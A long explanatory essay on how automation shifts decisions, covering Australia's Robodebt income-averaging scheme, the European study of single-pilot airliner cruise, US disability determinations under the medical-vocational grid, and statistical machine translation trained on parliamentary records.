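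Before 2015, officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, according to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reproduces the overview from the public inquiry's report. An officer looked through the file, contacted the recipient and, if the mismatch between income records remained, required the employer to provide detailed pay records. The department could claim a debt only after these checks.

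Income averaging means spreading a yearly income evenly across the fortnights. Officers seldom did this, and usually only with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the result was reliable, according to a summary of the inquiry's report released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

### The government's case for automation

The department received far more mismatches than its officers could review. In November 2014 it counted about 260,000 people with mismatches for the latest financial year, but had enough staff for about 30,000 reviews. It also had 866,857 unreviewed mismatches from the three years before that.

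Ministers argued that people who had been overpaid should return taxpayers' money. An online process would let the department check many more cases, and employers would no longer have to look up old pay records. Recipients could correct the figures before the department claimed a debt. The government expected a package of welfare measures in the 2015 budget to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through income matching.

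A mismatch between income records is a good reason to ask questions, and leaving nearly nine in ten mismatches unreviewed probably let some real overpayments stand. But officers had already reviewed the files with the largest discrepancies, so the inquiry thought they had probably found most of the overpaid money.

The plan to skip the officer's inquiries was the weaker part. In April 2014 Jason Ryman, a director in the department's compliance branch, asked colleagues why they needed "additional verification" to use "trusted third party data". The tax data was a reliable record of yearly income, but it couldn't show when during the year people had earned the money.

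The department had held income records for decades without using them to issue automated debt notices, so the records alone don't explain the scheme. The government's search for savings and the move to online services explain the timing better. The records let the government act on hundreds of thousands of cases without collecting new evidence.

### From mismatch to debt

The department ran trials and a manual version in 2015, then introduced the full online system in September 2016. It worked as follows:

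1. Software compared the income that employers had reported to the tax office with the income the recipient had declared.
2. If the figures didn't match, the department sent a letter telling the recipient to go online and confirm or correct the employer's figure.
3. If the recipient did not reply, agreed with the figure or failed to explain the mismatch, the software divided the income evenly among the fortnights in the employer's stated period, often the whole year.
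4. If the average for a fortnight was more than the recipient could earn before losing benefits, the software calculated an overpayment.
5. The department demanded repayment, often with a 10 per cent penalty. It could deduct the money from current benefits, send debt collectors or take the person's tax refund.

Officers previously had to find evidence of a debt, but under Robodebt the recipient had to disprove it, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months, and some of the employers had since gone out of business. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online.

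In the 2015 trials, about 60 per cent of recipients did not reply, and the online system later sent letters to addresses that former recipients had left years before. Replying honestly could also create a debt. If a recipient confirmed a correct yearly income, the software spread it over fortnights when they had earned nothing, without warning them that it would.

### An example of income averaging

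Suppose an employer reports paying someone A$26,000 and gives the whole financial year as the period. The person received benefits for the last 13 of the year's 26 fortnights and declared no income during them. Under a simplified rule, the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar a person earns above A$300 a fortnight.

Averaging assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, so the benefit should apparently have been lower by

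0.5 × (1,000 − 300) = A$350 a fortnight.

Over 13 fortnights, that makes a debt of A$4,550. But two people with very different incomes could have the same tax record:

| | Worked all year | Worked for half the year |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight before claiming | A$1,000 | A$2,000 |
| Income per fortnight on benefits | A$1,000 | none |
| Income declared on benefits | none | none |
| Debt according to averaging | A$4,550 | A$4,550 |
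| Actual debt | A$4,550 | none |

The first person hid their earnings and owes the money. The second reported everything correctly and owes nothing, but would get a bill for A$5,005, including the 10 per cent penalty. A call to the employer would have distinguished the two cases. A more precise tax record would have too, because the software would have found no debt for the second person if the employer had given the dates as July to December.

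Averaging was especially unreliable for students and people with irregular work. An expert witness at the inquiry wrote in The Conversation that the tax year and the academic year don't coincide, so a student's yearly income total can easily cover both months of full-time work and months of study.

The department had reason to expect errors, because its 2014 analysis found that just over 95 per cent of averaged debts differed from the manually calculated amounts. That figure includes any difference, so it doesn't mean that 95 per cent of the people owed nothing.

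### Legal advice and ignored warnings

In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. Officials in the Department of Human Services thought that one section of the Act allowed it, but that section applied only in specific circumstances. Human Services' own lawyers worried about accuracy and suggested that letters mention a possible debt without giving an amount. Ryman wrote that this "would appear to defeat the purpose".

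In February 2015, the social services minister, Scott Morrison, received a briefing that the scheme would need a change in the law. The proposal that Cabinet approved in March did not mention averaging and stated that the way income was assessed would not change.

The reuse of tax data was also legally doubtful. The tax office could disclose people's information for administering social security law, but *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, published by Self Employed Australia, questions whether it could do so lawfully without knowing how the department would use the data. A tax official testified that the office had taken no specific steps to check that every use was lawful. Officials had therefore reused the records without establishing that the tax office could lawfully share them for this purpose or that the records could prove a debt.

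Front-line staff noticed problems early. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told managers in 2016 that the process could not identify all the information needed to investigate a mismatch. In January 2017 a whistle-blower said that officers were not allowed to check the software's results against evidence that recipients or employers had already provided. By the end of that month, the department had claimed debts based on averaged income from 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those whose cases the online system had handled.

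The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, examined the scheme in early 2017. The Department of Social Services withheld its 2014 legal advice, then handed it over with a false explanation of why it no longer applied. In an April report, the Ombudsman concluded that the software's rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers went on citing the report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

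Members of a tribunal that heard benefit appeals also ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The Department of Human Services recalculated the debts in those cases but did not appeal the rulings or change the scheme. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so outsiders could not easily see the pattern. Recipients' incomes had become much more legible to the government, but its debt notices did not explain how it had calculated the debts.

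Two Federal Court cases in 2019 finally led the government to seek advice from the Solicitor-General, one of its most senior lawyers. The Solicitor-General advised that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence. On 19 November the government announced that it would stop claiming debts based solely on averaging, and the court soon declared one such debt invalid.

### Discretion moves to system designers

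In 2002 the Dutch public administration scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described what happens to officials' discretion when government agencies computerize. At first, officials meet members of the public and decide their cases. Later, officials decide by filling in forms on a screen, which leaves them less choice. Eventually the computer decides routine cases, and the people who design the system become the important decision-makers. Bovens and Zouridis based this account partly on Dutch student grants and traffic fines.

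Bovens and Zouridis argue that automation moves discretion instead of eliminating it. Someone still has to choose how to turn a law into software, and that choice affects everyone whose case the software handles. They thought computers had nearly perfected the application of the law in such agencies, but worried about who would supervise the designers and what would happen in unusual cases.

Robodebt supports their account of how discretion moves from officers to system designers. The designers decided in advance which income figure to trust, which fortnights to assign it to and what to infer if someone didn't reply. Officers had previously made these decisions one file at a time, so a mistake usually harmed one person. However, the most important "designers" were compliance managers and senior officials under pressure to find savings, not programmers. The case also counts against the idea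 that computers perfect the application of the law, since the software consistently applied an unlawful method.

Human involvement alone would not have prevented the harm. In the manual version that began in July 2015, staff handled the cases but still averaged the incomes of recipients who did not reply, much as welfare workers in Massachusetts had followed a worksheet they knew could be wrong. In 2017 the human services minister, Alan Tudge, added a manual step before the software could average someone's income. That step may have caught some errors, but averaging continued for more than two years afterward.

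The scheme also saved less labour than planned, even though software had replaced officers in many decisions. The online system worked so badly that the department took on many short-term and agency workers, partly to answer people's questions.

### Refunds, settlements and corruption findings

In 2020 the government agreed to refund averaged debts that people had paid and to cancel those still unpaid. The inquiry's overview puts the refunds at A$746 million and the total debt written off at A$1.751 billion. Estimates of how many people the scheme harmed vary. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims, a broader count than the 381,000 people who received refunds.

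A class action settled for A$112 million, but the inquiry later uncovered new evidence, and the government agreed to a further settlement in September 2025. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that a judge approved A$548.5 million in June 2026, including A$475 million for about 125,000 registered claimants, an average of A$3,800 each. SBS puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

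The company that funded the class action went to the appeals court in August over the payout (Caulfield, 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*). In September, Parliament passed a law exempting the compensation from tax and income tests, so that it would not reduce victims' benefits.

These costs did not influence the scheme's design. For years recipients paid for most of the errors, so e in the cost condition stayed low. Court cases eventually moved much of the loss back to the government, which paid more than it had expected the whole package to save.

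The National Anti-Corruption Commission began investigating six people in April 2025 and published its findings in March 2026. It found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a manager at the Department of Human Services, had intentionally misled Department of Social Services officials while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson, a senior official at the Department of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The Commission referred neither for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence.

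It cleared the other four, including Morrison, of corrupt conduct. Morrison (2026) said in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* that the findings supported his evidence that averaging was a longstanding practice. Averaging was longstanding, but the Commission's report describes the older practice as a fallback for cases where a full investigation had not produced enough information.

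### Payday records and the return of officers

When officials planned Robodebt, they already expected better income records. In November 2014 the Department of Human Services described the scheme as a clean-up before a new payroll system, then expected in 2016. The system, now called Single Touch Payroll, started for large employers in 2018 and for smaller ones in 2019. Employers use it to report wages to the tax office each payday.

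Since December 2020, Centrelink has counted wages when people receive them rather than when they earn them. It can also pre-fill a recipient's fortnightly report with payroll figures for them to confirm or correct. This largely fixes the problem in the example, because payday records would show that the second person had earned nothing while on benefits. Part of the fix was to change benefit law to suit the records, since employers know when they paid someone but may not report exactly when the person did the work.

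Recipients can also check a figure more easily when the payslip is two weeks old rather than five years old. But more legible income records do not determine who has to prove a debt, or stop officials from hiding legal advice. Accurate payday records could make it easier to issue debt notices automatically, with fewer mistakes but without adding human involvement.

Officers have regained only part of their old role. Since 2019, averaged income alone has not been enough to claim a debt, so someone may have to gather more evidence in an old case. But the legal change does not require a person to make the decision. In routine reporting, the recipient rather than an officer confirms the income figure, and software could often get the evidence it needs from payroll data.

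The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) also recommended a clear way to seek review of automated decisions, plain explanations of how the systems work, and publication of their rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. It proposed a body to audit these decisions. The government accepted all of the recommendations, at least in principle, but independent MP Kate Chaney's *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (March 2026) still called for stronger regulation of automated decisions.

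## Airline pilots and disability examiners: audited work that people still do

Flying an airliner is among the best-recorded jobs, and American disability claims are decided under some of the most explicit rules for any benefit, but people still do both. In 2025, researchers working for Europe's aviation regulator concluded that nobody could yet show that one pilot at the controls during cruise was as safe as two. The US Social Security Administration has used a table since 1979 to turn four facts about a claimant into a decision, but someone still has to judge how much physical work the claimant can do.

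### Checklists, recorders and routine monitoring

Standard operating procedures divide the work in each phase of a flight between the pilot flying, who controls the aircraft, and the pilot monitoring, who watches the instruments and calls out anything unusual. Checklists make the crew confirm the items that would be most dangerous to forget. They spread after a prototype Boeing bomber crashed in 1935 because its crew had left the controls locked. Since every crew at an airline uses the same procedures, two pilots who have never met can fly together safely.

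A flight data recorder stores measurements such as speed, height and control positions, at least 88 of them on newer American airliners. A second recorder captures cockpit sound. Investigators use both after accidents, but many airlines also copy the flight data after ordinary flights and use software to compare it with set limits. Suppose an airline wants aircraft to be within 10 knots of their target speed at 1,000 feet above the runway. If one arrives 18 knots too fast, the software flags it, and an analyst may ask the crew why. If many crews arrive too fast at the same airport, the airline may change the procedure.

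Flying is therefore both standardized and auditable, but the records show much more about what the aircraft did than about what the crew noticed. Four quiet hours over the Atlantic produce much the same data whether the monitoring pilot is alert or half asleep.

The monitoring also came too late to explain most cockpit automation. Airliners have landed automatically with passengers aboard since 1965, but the international standard requiring routine data monitoring on larger airliners dates from 2005. American airlines still do this monitoring voluntarily.

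### From five crew members to two

Some airliners of the 1950s carried a radio operator, a navigator and a flight engineer as well as two pilots. Better radios, self-contained navigation equipment and computerized engine monitoring eventually made all three unnecessary. American pilots' unions fought to keep a third person in the cockpit, but in 1981 a presidential task force found that two-pilot jets were safe. Since aviation has already automated a good deal of legible cockpit work, it is puzzling that it stopped at two people.

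On a normal flight, the autopilot follows the programmed route and holds altitude and speed for most of the journey. It can also land the plane in fog at airports equipped for it. The pilots taxi, usually take off by hand, talk to controllers and steer around storms. They also decide whether to divert, deal with failures, and check each other's work throughout.

### The European study of single-pilot cruise

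European rules require two pilots on commercial flights in any jet and in any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Long-haul flights often carry a third or fourth pilot so that two can be at the controls while others sleep. Manufacturers proposed "extended minimum-crew operations", in which one pilot could fly alone during cruise while the other rested. This might let airlines do without the extra pilots.

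The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned Dutch and German aerospace centres to find out whether this could be as safe as flying with two. In *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) examined what the second pilot contributes in scenarios ranging from a routine handover to an engine failure or a hijacking. They drew on earlier research, a large survey and two simulator experiments, one of which, according to EASA, took place in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich in September 2024. They found three main problems.

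One was noticing that the lone pilot had become ill or fallen asleep. In a simulation, pilots took about 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague was incapacitated, and no instrument could yet detect every kind of incapacitation. Cabin crew who checked every 15 minutes would take seven and a half minutes on average to discover a sudden collapse, five times as long as a pilot, and cargo flights have no cabin crew.

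Waking the second pilot was another problem. Grogginess after sleep, which researchers call sleep inertia, can last up to 35 minutes. The procedure under test barred the resting pilot from touching the controls or joining in decisions for 15 minutes after waking, but most pilots in one experiment found this hard to obey. A captain woken by an emergency is unlikely to wait that long. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a sleeping pilot has only 15 to 30 seconds to wake up, understand the danger and put on a mask before lack of oxygen makes them unable to act.

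The third was the loss of cross-checking. In one scenario, a lone pilot made a mistake when choosing a diversion airport, and nobody corrected it until the other pilot returned and they reviewed the decision together. Software could check some predictable tasks, but Rutten and colleagues found no technology or procedure that could replace the second pilot's checks in every situation.

Some results were more encouraging. Crews who had just cut short a solo period handled an engine fire as well as other crews, and the experiment found no effect of sleep inertia on their performance. But few crews took part, and the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire started. Eighty per cent of crews also reported high fatigue during the solo period.

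The study concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated", which is weaker than concluding that single-pilot cruise is dangerous. Manufacturers had not given the researchers details of some planned cockpit systems, so nobody could judge how well those would work. The result depended on who had the burden of proof. EASA wanted evidence of equal safety before changing the rule, whereas under Robodebt recipients had to disprove their debts.

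Flight trials alone could hardly provide that evidence. Suppose airliners now have one fatal accident in every five million flights. By a common statistical rule, after n flights without a fatal accident we can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about 3 ÷ n. Showing that single-pilot cruise was no worse would take 15 million flights without a fatal accident, or about 41 years at 1,000 flights a day. Manufacturers must therefore rely largely on simulators and engineering analysis, and persuade the regulator that these cover the failures that matter.

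### Regulators, manufacturers and unions in 2026

AIN (2025) reported that EASA would need more research and new technology before recommending single-pilot flying on large airliners. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* lists what the agency expects first, including systems to manage workload, monitor the pilot's health and recognize security threats. EASA remains open to cockpit AI more generally. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, describes the agency moving towards aviation-specific AI requirements as companies demonstrated new systems in Cologne.

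The US Federal Aviation Administration recently ended a 40-year single-pilot exemption affecting about 1,250 business jets (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*). The German article *FAA verwirft Sonderregelung für Citation-Jets* (2026) attributes the decision to fatal accidents and widespread breaches of the exemption's conditions. These jets have much simpler cockpits than the ones manufacturers have in mind for future airliners, so the accidents are weak evidence about those airliners. The breaches are more relevant because single-pilot cruise would also depend on crews following special conditions with nobody watching.

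According to EASA, manufacturers are still developing technology for single-pilot cruise. But Rutten and colleagues expected costs for new systems and training and no clear savings, assuming that limits on pilots' working hours stayed the same. Airlines would probably need longer permitted duty periods to benefit much.

Unions want to keep the two-pilot rule. On its campaign page, *Safety Starts With 2*, the International Transport Workers' Federation demands at least two pilots at every stage of every flight and calls anything less "cost-cutting sold as innovation". The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told FLYER that the idea of flying with fewer had stalled for now. Pilots have jobs at stake, but the European study supports their argument about cross-checking.

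Walsh (2026), in *Survey Finds Widespread Fatigue Among European Airline Pilots*, reports that nearly 77 per cent of respondents to a survey by the same association had experienced microsleeps in the cockpit in the previous four weeks. Tired pilots may have been more likely to answer, so the true share could be lower. If pilots nod off this often, flying with only one looks risky, but having two on duty doesn't guarantee that either is fully awake.

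### Five steps to a disability decision

The US Social Security Administration pays disability benefits to people who cannot do substantial work because of a long-lasting or fatal condition. It receives about 2.2 million claims a year. Agency-funded state offices make the first decision. Claimants they refuse can ask them to reconsider, then request a hearing before a federal administrative law judge.

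The agency's slides in the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Medical Record* (2026) set out five steps for adults:

1. Is the claimant earning too much to qualify? The limit in 2026 is $1,690 a month, or $2,830 for a blind person.
2. Does the claimant have a severe impairment that has lasted, or should last, at least 12 months, or that is likely to be fatal?
3. Does it meet or equal the criteria in an official list of very severe impairments? If so, the agency approves the claim. If not, the claim goes on to the next step.
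4. Can the claimant still do their previous work?
5. If not, could they adjust to other work?

Until 1978, the Social Security Administration relied on vocational experts to testify at hearings about which jobs a claimant could do, so the decision at step five could depend on which expert testified. The agency explains in its manual (Social Security Administration, 2024) that it published the medical-vocational guidelines in 1979 to make these decisions more consistent. Their tables, known as "the grid", contain about 80 rules. Each rule combines an age group, a level of education, a type of work experience and a "residual functional capacity", meaning the most a person can still do in a job. If all four findings match a rule, that rule decides the claim.

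### Carmen Campbell's claim

Carmen Campbell was born in Panama, went to school through the sixth grade and moved to the United States in 1964. The government told the U.S. Supreme Court that she had worked as a seamstress and a hotel maid and had injured her back moving a laundry truck. She applied for disability benefits in 1979. The state agency refused her claim twice, and she asked for a hearing.

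The judge found that her back kept her from returning to her old job, but that she could still do "light work". This generally means lifting up to 20 pounds and standing or walking for most of the day. According to the Social Security Administration's *SSR 83-46c* (1983), the judge also found that she was 52. Her education was limited and her previous jobs were unskilled. The grid puts people aged 50 to 54 in one group, and its rule for her combination of facts gave the answer "not disabled". Changing any one of several findings would have reversed it:

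| Findings | Rule | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 52, limited education, unskilled work, capable of light work | 202.10 | Not disabled |
| Same, but capable only of sedentary work | 201.09 | Disabled |
| Same as the first row, but aged 55 | 202.01 | Disabled |
| Same as the first row, but unable to read or write | 202.09 | Disabled |

A programmer could easily code every row of the grid. Age comes from a birth certificate, and education and past jobs are usually fairly easy to establish. Choosing between light and sedentary work is much harder, because it largely depends on whether a person with a bad back can stay on their feet for about six hours a day or only about two.

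Campbell appealed, and a lower court held that the agency had to identify particular jobs she could do. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this in *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983). The law required the agency to assess each claimant's abilities individually, and the judge had done so. But the number of suitable jobs in the national economy did not depend on who was claiming, so the agency could settle that question once by rule instead of hearing evidence in every case.

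Jerry Mashaw, a Yale law professor, published *Bureaucratic Justice*, the best-known defence of this kind of administration, in the same year. It describes three ideals for deciding disability claims. Under bureaucratic rationality, officials apply a programme's rules accurately and at reasonable cost. Under professional treatment, a doctor or counsellor uses expert judgement to help the person. Under moral judgement, a court-like hearing decides what someone deserves. Mashaw argued that bureaucratic rationality could be a form of justice in its own right, since claimants also benefit from an agency that makes few mistakes and treats like cases alike.

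The grid fits bureaucratic rationality almost perfectly, and so would accurate software. But the American process also includes doctors and hearings, which draw more on the other two ideals. Someone who values hearings because they let claimants explain their lives in person may not accept a program as a substitute, even if the program makes fewer mistakes.

### What the grid leaves open

An examiner estimates a claimant's capacity from test results, doctors' opinions, treatment history, and what the claimant and others report. One patient with a damaged spine works full time while another with similar scans can hardly sit through an interview. The examiner has to judge how far the records support the second patient's account of the pain.

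The National Academy of Social Insurance's *Phase One Report* (2025) notes that approval rates long ranged from 10 to 90 per cent between individual judges, although the agency has since narrowed the differences. The judges all used the same grid, so much of the variation probably came from how they assessed the evidence.

This makes the agency's large archive less useful for training software than it looks. A system trained on past decisions would learn from judges who disagreed with one another, and no later test shows who was right. Researchers could check whether refused claimants went back to work, but a person may be unemployed because nobody hired them, or may work despite severe pain. Better records help with undisputed facts, but they do not provide an agreed answer about whether a claimant can work.

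The grid also doesn't cover every claimant. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Listing of Medical-Vocational Guidelines in appendix 2* requires decision-makers to consider all the relevant facts when a claimant's findings don't match a rule. For example, the grid alone can't decide the claim of someone who can lift 50 pounds but has severe depression.

### Software and decision-makers since 2025

The agency already uses software at several points before and after a decision, but people still make the decision itself. An inventory from the Social Security Administration (2024) describes a model trained on data from millions of past applications. It finds new claims that are likely to succeed and moves them to the front of the queue. Another tool, IMAGEN, searches medical files for important evidence. One file can exceed 1,000 pages, about 80 per cent of it unstructured text, according to the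 National Academy of Social Insurance. A third tool, Insight, checks judges' draft decisions for weaknesses and inconsistencies.

Records are also becoming easier for machines to use. *Social Security expands electronic health record sharing to speed up disability claims* (Robles, 2026) quotes an official saying that the agency can get complete, structured records for some claimants within seconds or minutes. That removes weeks of waiting for faxes, but the records may still not show how long a claimant can stand.

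The largest recent change in who decides disability claims removed doctors from some cases and left the decision to another person, the examiner. Under the law, a physician or psychologist generally completes the medical part of a first review. In January 2025 the Social Security Administration's *Temporary Instructions* let experienced examiners approve some adults' claims without either, if the physical impairments alone justified full approval. Examiners cannot use this power to deny a claim. The agency wanted to reduce a backlog of more than 1.12 million claims and had too few doctors.

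*70th Anniversary of the Social Security Disability Insurance Program* (Ortis, 2026) reports that the change had sped up more than 150,000 cases. The Washington Examiner's *Social Security cuts backlog for disability claims by 30%, agency says* (2026) counts 2.3 million claims processed in fiscal 2025. At that pace, examiners decided roughly 4 per cent of claims this way over the programme's first year and a half. Ortis also reports that examiners were clearing 13 per cent more cases a week and judges nearly 20 per cent more a day. If their hours were unchanged, examiners spent about 12 per cent less time on each case and judges about 17 per cent less. Better tools may have saved that time, but examiners and judges may also have read less carefully.

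The Social Security Administration plans to use more AI but has not announced that software will decide claims. Its *Request for Information (RFI)* (2026), issued in August, invited ideas for using AI agents across its programmes. The request covers staffing, technical systems and accountability, but does not specify who or what would make disability decisions. The agency now calls its AI "super intelligence" on its *Super intelligence at Social Security* page, but there is no sign that this changes an examiner's authority.

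Software can still cause errors when a person is in charge. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs separate disability benefits, promised that people would keep doing the work (Robles, 2026, *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say*). In November, employees there told Hogan that an automated tool meant to speed up reviews was making mistakes that could delay or deny benefits (Hogan, 2026, *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar*). An employee who relies on a tool to find the evidence may never see what the tool missed.

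### Why people remain

The cost of a crash only partly explains why airlines keep a second pilot. Suppose removing one pilot from a long flight saves $2,000 and a crash costs the airline $1 billion. The savings would cover one extra crash every 500,000 flights, which is ten times the accident rate assumed above. An airline that considered only its own costs might therefore accept much less safety than passengers have now. EASA's insistence that flights with one pilot be as safe as flights with two does more to keep the second pilot in the cockpit than the airline's finances do.

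This reason should weaken as AI improves, but probably slowly, because rare failures take a long time to measure. It explains little about disability claims, where wrong decisions are fairly common. A wrongful refusal may also do the agency little harm, as in food assistance.

AI is also getting better at using information that standard forms leave out. A language model can read a doctor's free-text notes, and a camera can track a pilot's eyelids. Detecting a drowsy pilot is mainly a technical problem, and engineers can test their systems on people who are known to be asleep. But a better model for judging whether someone can work may find every relevant line in a 1,000-page file without resolving the disagreement about pain that divided the judges.

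More accurate software does not weaken claimants' right to a hearing. Congress could change the law, or the agency could use software to approve so many claims that few people needed a hearing, but better AI would not automatically lead to either. *Heckler v. Campbell* allows the agency to settle general facts by rule but requires it to assess each claimant individually. The Court had no reason in 1983 to consider whether a machine could make that assessment.

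Unions have a mixed record of protecting jobs. They could not save the flight engineer's position, and the Social Security Administration cut more than 7,100 jobs, over 13 per cent of its workforce, in its largest staffing cut ever, according to Fortune (2026). Pilots have more leverage than most workers because an airline cannot legally fly without them. Better AI weakens their argument that two pilots are safer than one, but their bargaining power could last as long as the law requires them.

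Public trust is the hardest reason to assess. Passengers already ride driverless trains, so they may come to accept fewer pilots after years of safe flights, but one well-publicized crash could set back that acceptance regardless of the average accident rate. Disability claimants may judge a system by whether they can explain themselves and get an answer they understand, and higher accuracy would help with neither.

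### Rules that name who must decide

The two-pilot rule protects a job directly by specifying who must do it, like the American rules on mammogram readers and on public employees in food assistance. It also makes two pilots the standard that any replacement has to match. Without the rule, manufacturers might have had to show only that one pilot was safe enough.

Such protection depends on how the rule is worded and who can change it. EASA opened a rulemaking task to consider single-pilot cruise, so it could relax the two-pilot rule once it had the evidence. The American disability statute requires only "every reasonable effort" to have a doctor review a claim. A state office that has failed to recruit anyone can still meet this standard by documenting steps such as advertising jobs and offering flexible hours. It can then let examiners approve eligible claims alone.

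An earlier exception came closer to combining software with a single decision-maker. The Social Security Administration's *Disability Determinations by State Agency Disability Examiners* (2010) let examiners approve certain claims without a doctor, including those the agency's predictive model had flagged as likely to succeed. That authority was due to lapse in December 2018, according to J. J. Keller's copy of the regulation. The current exception runs until 16 January 2027. Neither allowed software to approve a claim by itself, but both show that an agency can require fewer people to agree to a decision while the law still names a doctor.

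## Translation and software: automation without an oversight mandate

AI now writes much of the world's new software, and it learned from records that engineers kept for their own use. Hardly any regulator required those records, so automation doesn't need an oversight mandate. Translation is a less clear example. Nobody required translators to open their work to inspection, but much of the text that early translation software learned from came from parliaments and international bodies, which published in several languages for reasons of law and accountability.

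### Rules that could translate the weather

The Canadian government spent about 16 years trying to automate translation. Its Translation Bureau had to put each day's parliamentary record, Hansard, into English and French overnight. According to the Canadian magazine The Walrus, the government committed $1.6 million in 1965 to research on doing this by computer. A team in Montreal, which at one point had more than 25 linguists, lexicographers and programmers, analysed the grammar of both languages and wrote rules for turning one into the other. A team in Saskatchewan relied more on how often parts of speech followed one another, and aimed for rough output that a person could edit. The Bureau wanted polished French, and the Saskatchewan team lost its funding.

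The project closed in 1981 without a system that could translate the debates. It did produce one for weather bulletins, which use a small vocabulary and repeat the same kinds of sentence, so a set of rules can cover most of them. Translating parliamentary speech takes far more tacit knowledge.

### How IBM learned from Hansard

In the mid-1980s, an IBM laboratory in New York State received a magnetic tape holding 14 years of Hansard, the record of Canada's parliamentary proceedings. Nobody seems to know who sent it or whether they had permission. *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation* (Brown, Cocke and colleagues, 1990) explains that Canadian law required the proceedings in both English and French. The researchers therefore had about 100 million English words with the corresponding French, from which they extracted about three million sentence pairs.

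They treated translation as a guess about probabilities. Given a French sentence T, the program looks for the English sentence S that maximizes

Pr(S) × Pr(T | S).

Pr(S) is how likely S is as a piece of English, and Pr(T | S) is how likely a translator is to turn S into T. The program estimates Pr(S) from English text alone. It needs paired sentences to estimate Pr(T | S), but the pairs don't show which words correspond.

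The program works that out by repeated guessing. Suppose it has only two pairs, "blue house" with "maison bleue" and "house" with "maison". It begins by treating every match as equally likely. In each round it divides the credit for a French word among the English words in the same pair, in proportion to its current estimates, then recalculates the estimates from the credit. In this simplified version, which ignores word order, the estimates change as follows:

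| | "house" gives "maison" | "house" gives "bleue" | "blue" gives "maison" | "blue" gives "bleue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Round 1 | 75% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Round 2 | 83% | 17% | 37.5% | 62.5% |

The second pair shows which words match, because "maison" can only match "house". The IBM team did this for 9,000 words in each language, using 40,000 sentence pairs. The program calculated that "the" usually becomes "le" or "la". It also calculated that the most likely French for "hear" was "bravo", because English-speaking members shout "Hear, hear!" where French-speaking ones shout "Bravo!"

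Other institutions' records soon served the same purpose. For *Europarl*, Koehn (2005) collected about 30 million words of European Parliament proceedings in each of 11 languages and trained translation systems for all 110 language pairs in about three weeks. The neural networks that replaced these statistical systems started from similar material. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014) drew on 850 million words of English and French text, 57 per cent of it from the United Nations (421 million words) and the European Parliament (61 million), although the researchers cut the collection to 348 million words before training.

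### An accountability rule for somebody else

Hansard lets voters supervise members of parliament, and publishing it in both languages lets French and English speakers do so on equal terms. IBM's program learned from it to do the translators' work, not the politicians', although Hansard was never designed to supervise translators. Similarly, in Robodebt, tax records meant for overseeing taxpayers helped to replace benefits officers. A mandate can therefore expose an occupation to automation even if its drafters never thought about that occupation.

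The public records probably brought machine translation forward by some years. Brown and colleagues blamed the failure of earlier statistical attempts on weak computers and a shortage of machine-readable text, and Hansard eased the shortage. By 2014 researchers had a substitute for public records in text gathered by automated crawling, which supplied more than 360 million of the 850 million words.

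Translation companies were also building private archives called translation memories, which are databases that store each segment of a text beside its translation so that translators can reuse it. Yamada (2026), in *Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI*, points out that this format is ideal for training software. Agencies used the archives to keep terms consistent and to pay translators less for sentences resembling old ones, and some large agencies later trained their own translation systems on them. The companies made translation legible for commercial reasons, so translators probably would not have escaped automation even if every parliament had published in one language.

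### Translators' work and pay

Google Translate was already reducing demand for translators before today's language models arrived. Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025), in *Lost in translation*, found that translator employment declined in American areas where more people used the tool. Their underlying study covers 695 local labour markets and uses a statistical method meant to separate the software's effect from other local differences. *How AI has de-skilled translation*, on the Financial Times' Chinese site (FT中文网), reports that translators' pay peaked relative to the average around 2010 and then declined. More recently, the number of translators has fallen too.

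*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) summarizes research showing that freelancers' earnings also fell after Google Translate, with no significant change in prices. This suggests the fall came more from lost work than from lower rates. In a January 2024 survey by Britain's Society of Authors, cited by Yamada, more than a third of the translators who responded said they had lost work because of generative AI, and more than 40 per cent said their income had lost value. Translators with a grievance may have been more likely to respond.

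Figures from China are more mixed. A newspaper report, *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”* (樊, 2026), quotes the head of a Beijing translation school on the industry's latest statistics. Technology alone completes nearly 30 per cent of translation tasks, which counts as substitution, and people edit a machine's draft in about another 40 per cent. The industry's output fell in 2025, but the statistics exclude technology companies that now sell AI translation. About 6.9 million people still work in translation in China, and their number is growing by 0.9 per cent a year.

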